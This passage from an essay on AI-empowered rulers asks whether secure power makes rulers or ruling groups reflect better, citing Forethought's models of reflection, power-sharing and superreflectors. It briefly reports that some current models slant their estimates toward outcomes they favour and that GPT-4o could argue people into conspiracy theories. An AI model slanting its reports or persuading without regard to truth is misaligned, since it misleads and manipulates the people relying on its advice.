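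This difficulty affects everyone, not only ideologues, and it doesn't make all methods equally good. With AI's help, the group could easily try many methods and look for conclusions that nearly all of them support. If its members concluded that persecution was wrong whether they started from principles or from cases, and in whatever order they heard the arguments, they would have a better reason to believe it than any single method could give them. However, if the group chose only methods compatible with its doctrine, their conclusions would agree whether or not the doctrine was right.

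The group could also test whether an adviser can argue people into the opposite view just as easily. When researchers let GPT-4o make things up, it could argue people into conspiracy theories as easily as out of them. If an adviser could have persuaded the group of either answer, its persuasiveness is little reason to accept the one it gave.

Choosing a method of reflection early might also help. Forethought notes that people don't yet know what they would value after reflection, so they might agree now to a widely accepted method that they would reject once they knew its result. This would work less well for a group that could already guess which of its doctrines an open method would threaten.

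### Whether secure power makes people wiser

Some writers on AI reject the pessimistic argument because they think secure power would remove much of what makes rulers reason badly. Past rulers often risked death if they lost power, which gave them a strong motive to believe whatever justified keeping it. They competed with rivals and needed other people's land and labour. They also relied on subordinates who had reasons to mislead them. For example, the Soviet party chief in Ryazan promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that production fell sharply in later years. On this view, a ruler with honest AI and no rivals would have none of these problems.

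These optimists also think that very capable AI wouldn't flatter a ruler by accident, because it couldn't plan and invent at a superhuman level without being good at telling truth from fiction. He would have to ask for it. Ordinary self-deception works because people don't notice it, as in Kunda's example of the hopeful student, but a ruler who told his AI to soften its criticism would remember doing so. Over decades or centuries he would also hear people call him a tyrant, and he might eventually ask the AI whether they were right.

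The argument about memory is good, but it applies only to obvious requests. A ruler might ask for shorter reports, for advice that takes the party's principles as given, or for help carrying out a decision instead of revisiting it. Each request is reasonable and none feels like asking for flattery, but together they could remove most criticism. In a group, the people who rely on the AI may also not be the ones who instructed it.

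An AI that can recognize the truth will not necessarily report it. Some current models already slant their estimates towards outcomes they have apparently learned to favour.

The optimists concede that leaders tend to gather flatterers, stick to bad decisions and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that these habits could lead a ruler to ask his AI to flatter him. Critics doubt that he would even accept an AI that second-guessed him. The American government has already demanded that Anthropic's AI place no restrictions on the government, though that dispute was about what officials could use the AI for, not whether it could criticize their values.

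Security might not improve a ruler's values either. Many people are physically safe but still worry about what others think of them, and a ruler might want admiration just as much. He might also be so comfortable that he never feels a need to question himself.

Forethought's figures on billionaires offer a rough test of whether security makes people more generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. But they probably reinvest most of their income, and charity may make up 20 to 50% of what they spend. They also have rivals, so they are not a close match for a ruler who has none.

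Pessimists and optimists draw different lessons from King Leopold II, who treated Belgians far better than he treated the people of the Congo, where he was much less accountable. Pessimists conclude that unaccountable power matters more than the ruler's character. Optimists reply that he abused the Congolese to profit from rubber, and that a ruler whose machines did all the work would have no such motive. But such a ruler would also have less practical reason to keep people healthy and content, so his treatment of them would depend mostly on his values.

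Optimists expect those values to be mostly kind, because most people have more empathy than malice. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people that complicates this. Some respondents thought that humanity should create a hell, if none existed, to make the wicked suffer terribly for eternity. They also said that evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. People who gave all three answers made up 11 to 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

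Answering a survey is very different from building a hell, and some of these people might change their minds if they thought about it longer. But a ruler's fear of losing power doesn't easily explain their answers, so we can't assume that secure power would change such views.

Optimists can also argue that a ruler with centuries to think needs to open his mind only once. But he might close it first, by making his doctrine permanent or by altering his own brain so that he could no longer doubt it. Suppose that each year he has a probability a of beginning open reflection and a probability b of ruling it out for good. If he has unlimited time:

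probability that reflection comes first = a / (a + b)

Suppose that in any given period, a ruler has a 1% chance of starting to reflect openly and a 3% chance of making his beliefs permanent. He then has a 25% chance of ever reflecting openly, however long he lives. If his chance of making his beliefs permanent is only 0.1% per period, his chance of ever reflecting openly is 91%. Optimists think that rulers are unlikely to make their beliefs permanent, because doing so means giving up the freedom to change one's mind. This is plausible for a ruler who is curious or unsure. But fanatical ideologies typically forbid questioning, according to *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, so a fanatic would probably want to make his doctrine permanent.

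### What a ruler's mistakes cost

The argument from incentives was about ordinary citizens. A ruler's incentives are different and depend on whether he rules alone. The table compares a voter with a sole ruler and a member of a ruling group, assuming that no outsider can remove either ruler.

| Person | Cost of a factual mistake | What might expose a mistake about values | Cost of abandoning the doctrine |
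|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | Almost none | Objections from other people | May lose friends or income |
| Sole ruler | His plans fail, but others usually suffer first | Objections he chooses to hear | Little, since nobody can punish him |
| Member of a ruling group | The group's plans fail, and members may blame each other | Objections that colleagues dare to make | May lose his position or worse |

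If a ruler wrongly believes that a new farming method will double the harvest, he will get less grain than he planned for. Unlike a voter, he therefore has a reason to find out the truth. But the Danish councillors showed that responsibility doesn't remove bias.

A secure ruler may also suffer little from his mistakes. A famine kills farmers long before it threatens him, and if no famine can bring him down, he can go on believing in the method that caused it. Optimists who value security because it frees him from fear also have to consider that it protects him from the consequences of being wrong.

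Mistakes about values are harder to detect than mistakes about facts. Suppose a ruler wrongly believes that the suffering of dissidents doesn't matter. His prisons may run exactly as he planned, which may make him more confident. AI advisers can offer arguments and describe what the prisoners go through, but they can't point to a failed prediction to show him that he is wrong.

If there are no independent moral truths, it is unclear what would make the ruler's belief mistaken. It might be mistaken if he would reject it after reflecting in some suitable way, but then he would again have to decide which ways of reflecting are suitable.

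Ideologies mix factual claims with values. A party may want to crush its opponents because it thinks they are planning a massacre, and evidence can show whether they are. For each claim in the party's doctrine, advisers could ask what its members would expect to see if the claim were false. Wherever this question has an answer, evidence can in principle correct the belief. Correcting such beliefs could undermine much of a fanatical movement's worldview because, as *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out, fanatics often blame an enemy for nearly all their problems. Someone who simply thinks the enemy's suffering is good would be much harder to correct.

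Outside pressure has also changed people's values. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against the practice after intense pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Forethought cites this as an example of how pressure to conform can eventually change what people believe. Pressure can make people reconsider, but it doesn't reliably lead them to the truth, since conquerors have also spread their religions by force.

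Forethought also credits much of the decline in discrimination and cruelty to people who protested, went on strike and argued for their own rights. The subjects of a secure ruling group could still argue for their rights, but the group could ignore them.

Loyalty may matter less to a sole ruler than to members of a ruling group, because nobody could punish him for abandoning the doctrine. If identity-protective cognition comes from the fear of losing one's place in a group, he should be less prone to it than almost anyone, although habits he formed on the way to power might last.

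Members of a ruling group still depend on one another. In fanatical movements, members often try to outdo each other by adopting more extreme views and punishing the slightest dissent. A member of such a group might use his AI adviser to prove his own loyalty instead of looking for the group's mistakes.

A group like this can keep a doctrine that none of its members still believes. Suppose all ten members privately doubt it, but each will say so only after two others have. Nobody speaks, and everyone takes the silence for agreement. If one member were willing to speak first and another to follow him, the other eight would join in. An AI could reveal the doubts by running an anonymous vote, but only if the members trusted it not to report them.

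### Disagreement among equals

If flatterers and frightened colleagues are the problem, a ruler needs critics he can't dismiss. In *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought expects most of the benefit of facing equals who disagree to come from increasing the number of people in power from one to somewhere between 10 and 100. Replacing one like-minded group with several could have a similar effect. For example, a coup by government officials and an AI company's staff together might lead to better reflection than a coup by either group alone.

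These figures are guesses based on the assumption that powerful people differ from each other as much as randomly chosen people do. Forethought warns that members of a small group that seized power would probably be much more alike. Fifty officials who rose through the same party might challenge each other less than five strangers would, so we can learn little from a group's size unless we know how it chose its members.

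Forethought also considers how likely a group is to include a "superreflector", someone who would have AI build the best case for every known set of values and invent millions of new ones. If a share p of people are superreflectors, and N randomly chosen people hold power, the chance that at least one of them is a superreflector is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Forethought guesses that p, the chance that a random person is a superreflector, is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10. A group of ten people would then have between a 0.1% and a 65% chance of including one, and a group of 100 between a 1% chance and near certainty. This range is too wide to help much in predicting what a particular group would do. A committed ideological group would probably be less likely than a random one to include a superreflector, since someone who builds the best case for rival ideologies is unlikely to rise in a movement that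 punishes doubt.

In Forethought's models, sharing power also makes it more likely that somebody in power has good values and can bargain with the others to realise them. With this included, the models give the best results when between 10,000 and 1 million people hold power, far more than are needed for most of the benefit from disagreement.

The optimists about secure rule argue that sharing power would bring back the fear and competition that distort rulers' judgement, because people with comparable power can threaten each other. Some writers also doubt that spreading power would preserve useful debate, because AI could become so persuasive that winning an argument would have little to do with being right. A sufficiently wise ruler could instead set up new institutions to criticize him, but only if he already wanted to find out where he was wrong.

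Disagreement can help only if powerful people listen to each other. Forethought points out that they might instead retreat into separate circles of friends who depend on them and AIs that flatter them.

AI critics could supply the arguments that a colleague with equal power would make, and probably better ones, but they couldn't block a decision as that colleague might. The group could give them a similar role by promising not to make any doctrine permanent until it had answered a critic it had not chosen. This would protect the group from its own haste while it kept the promise. But nobody outside the group could enforce the promise, so the group could break it as soon as a critic raised an objection it couldn't answer.
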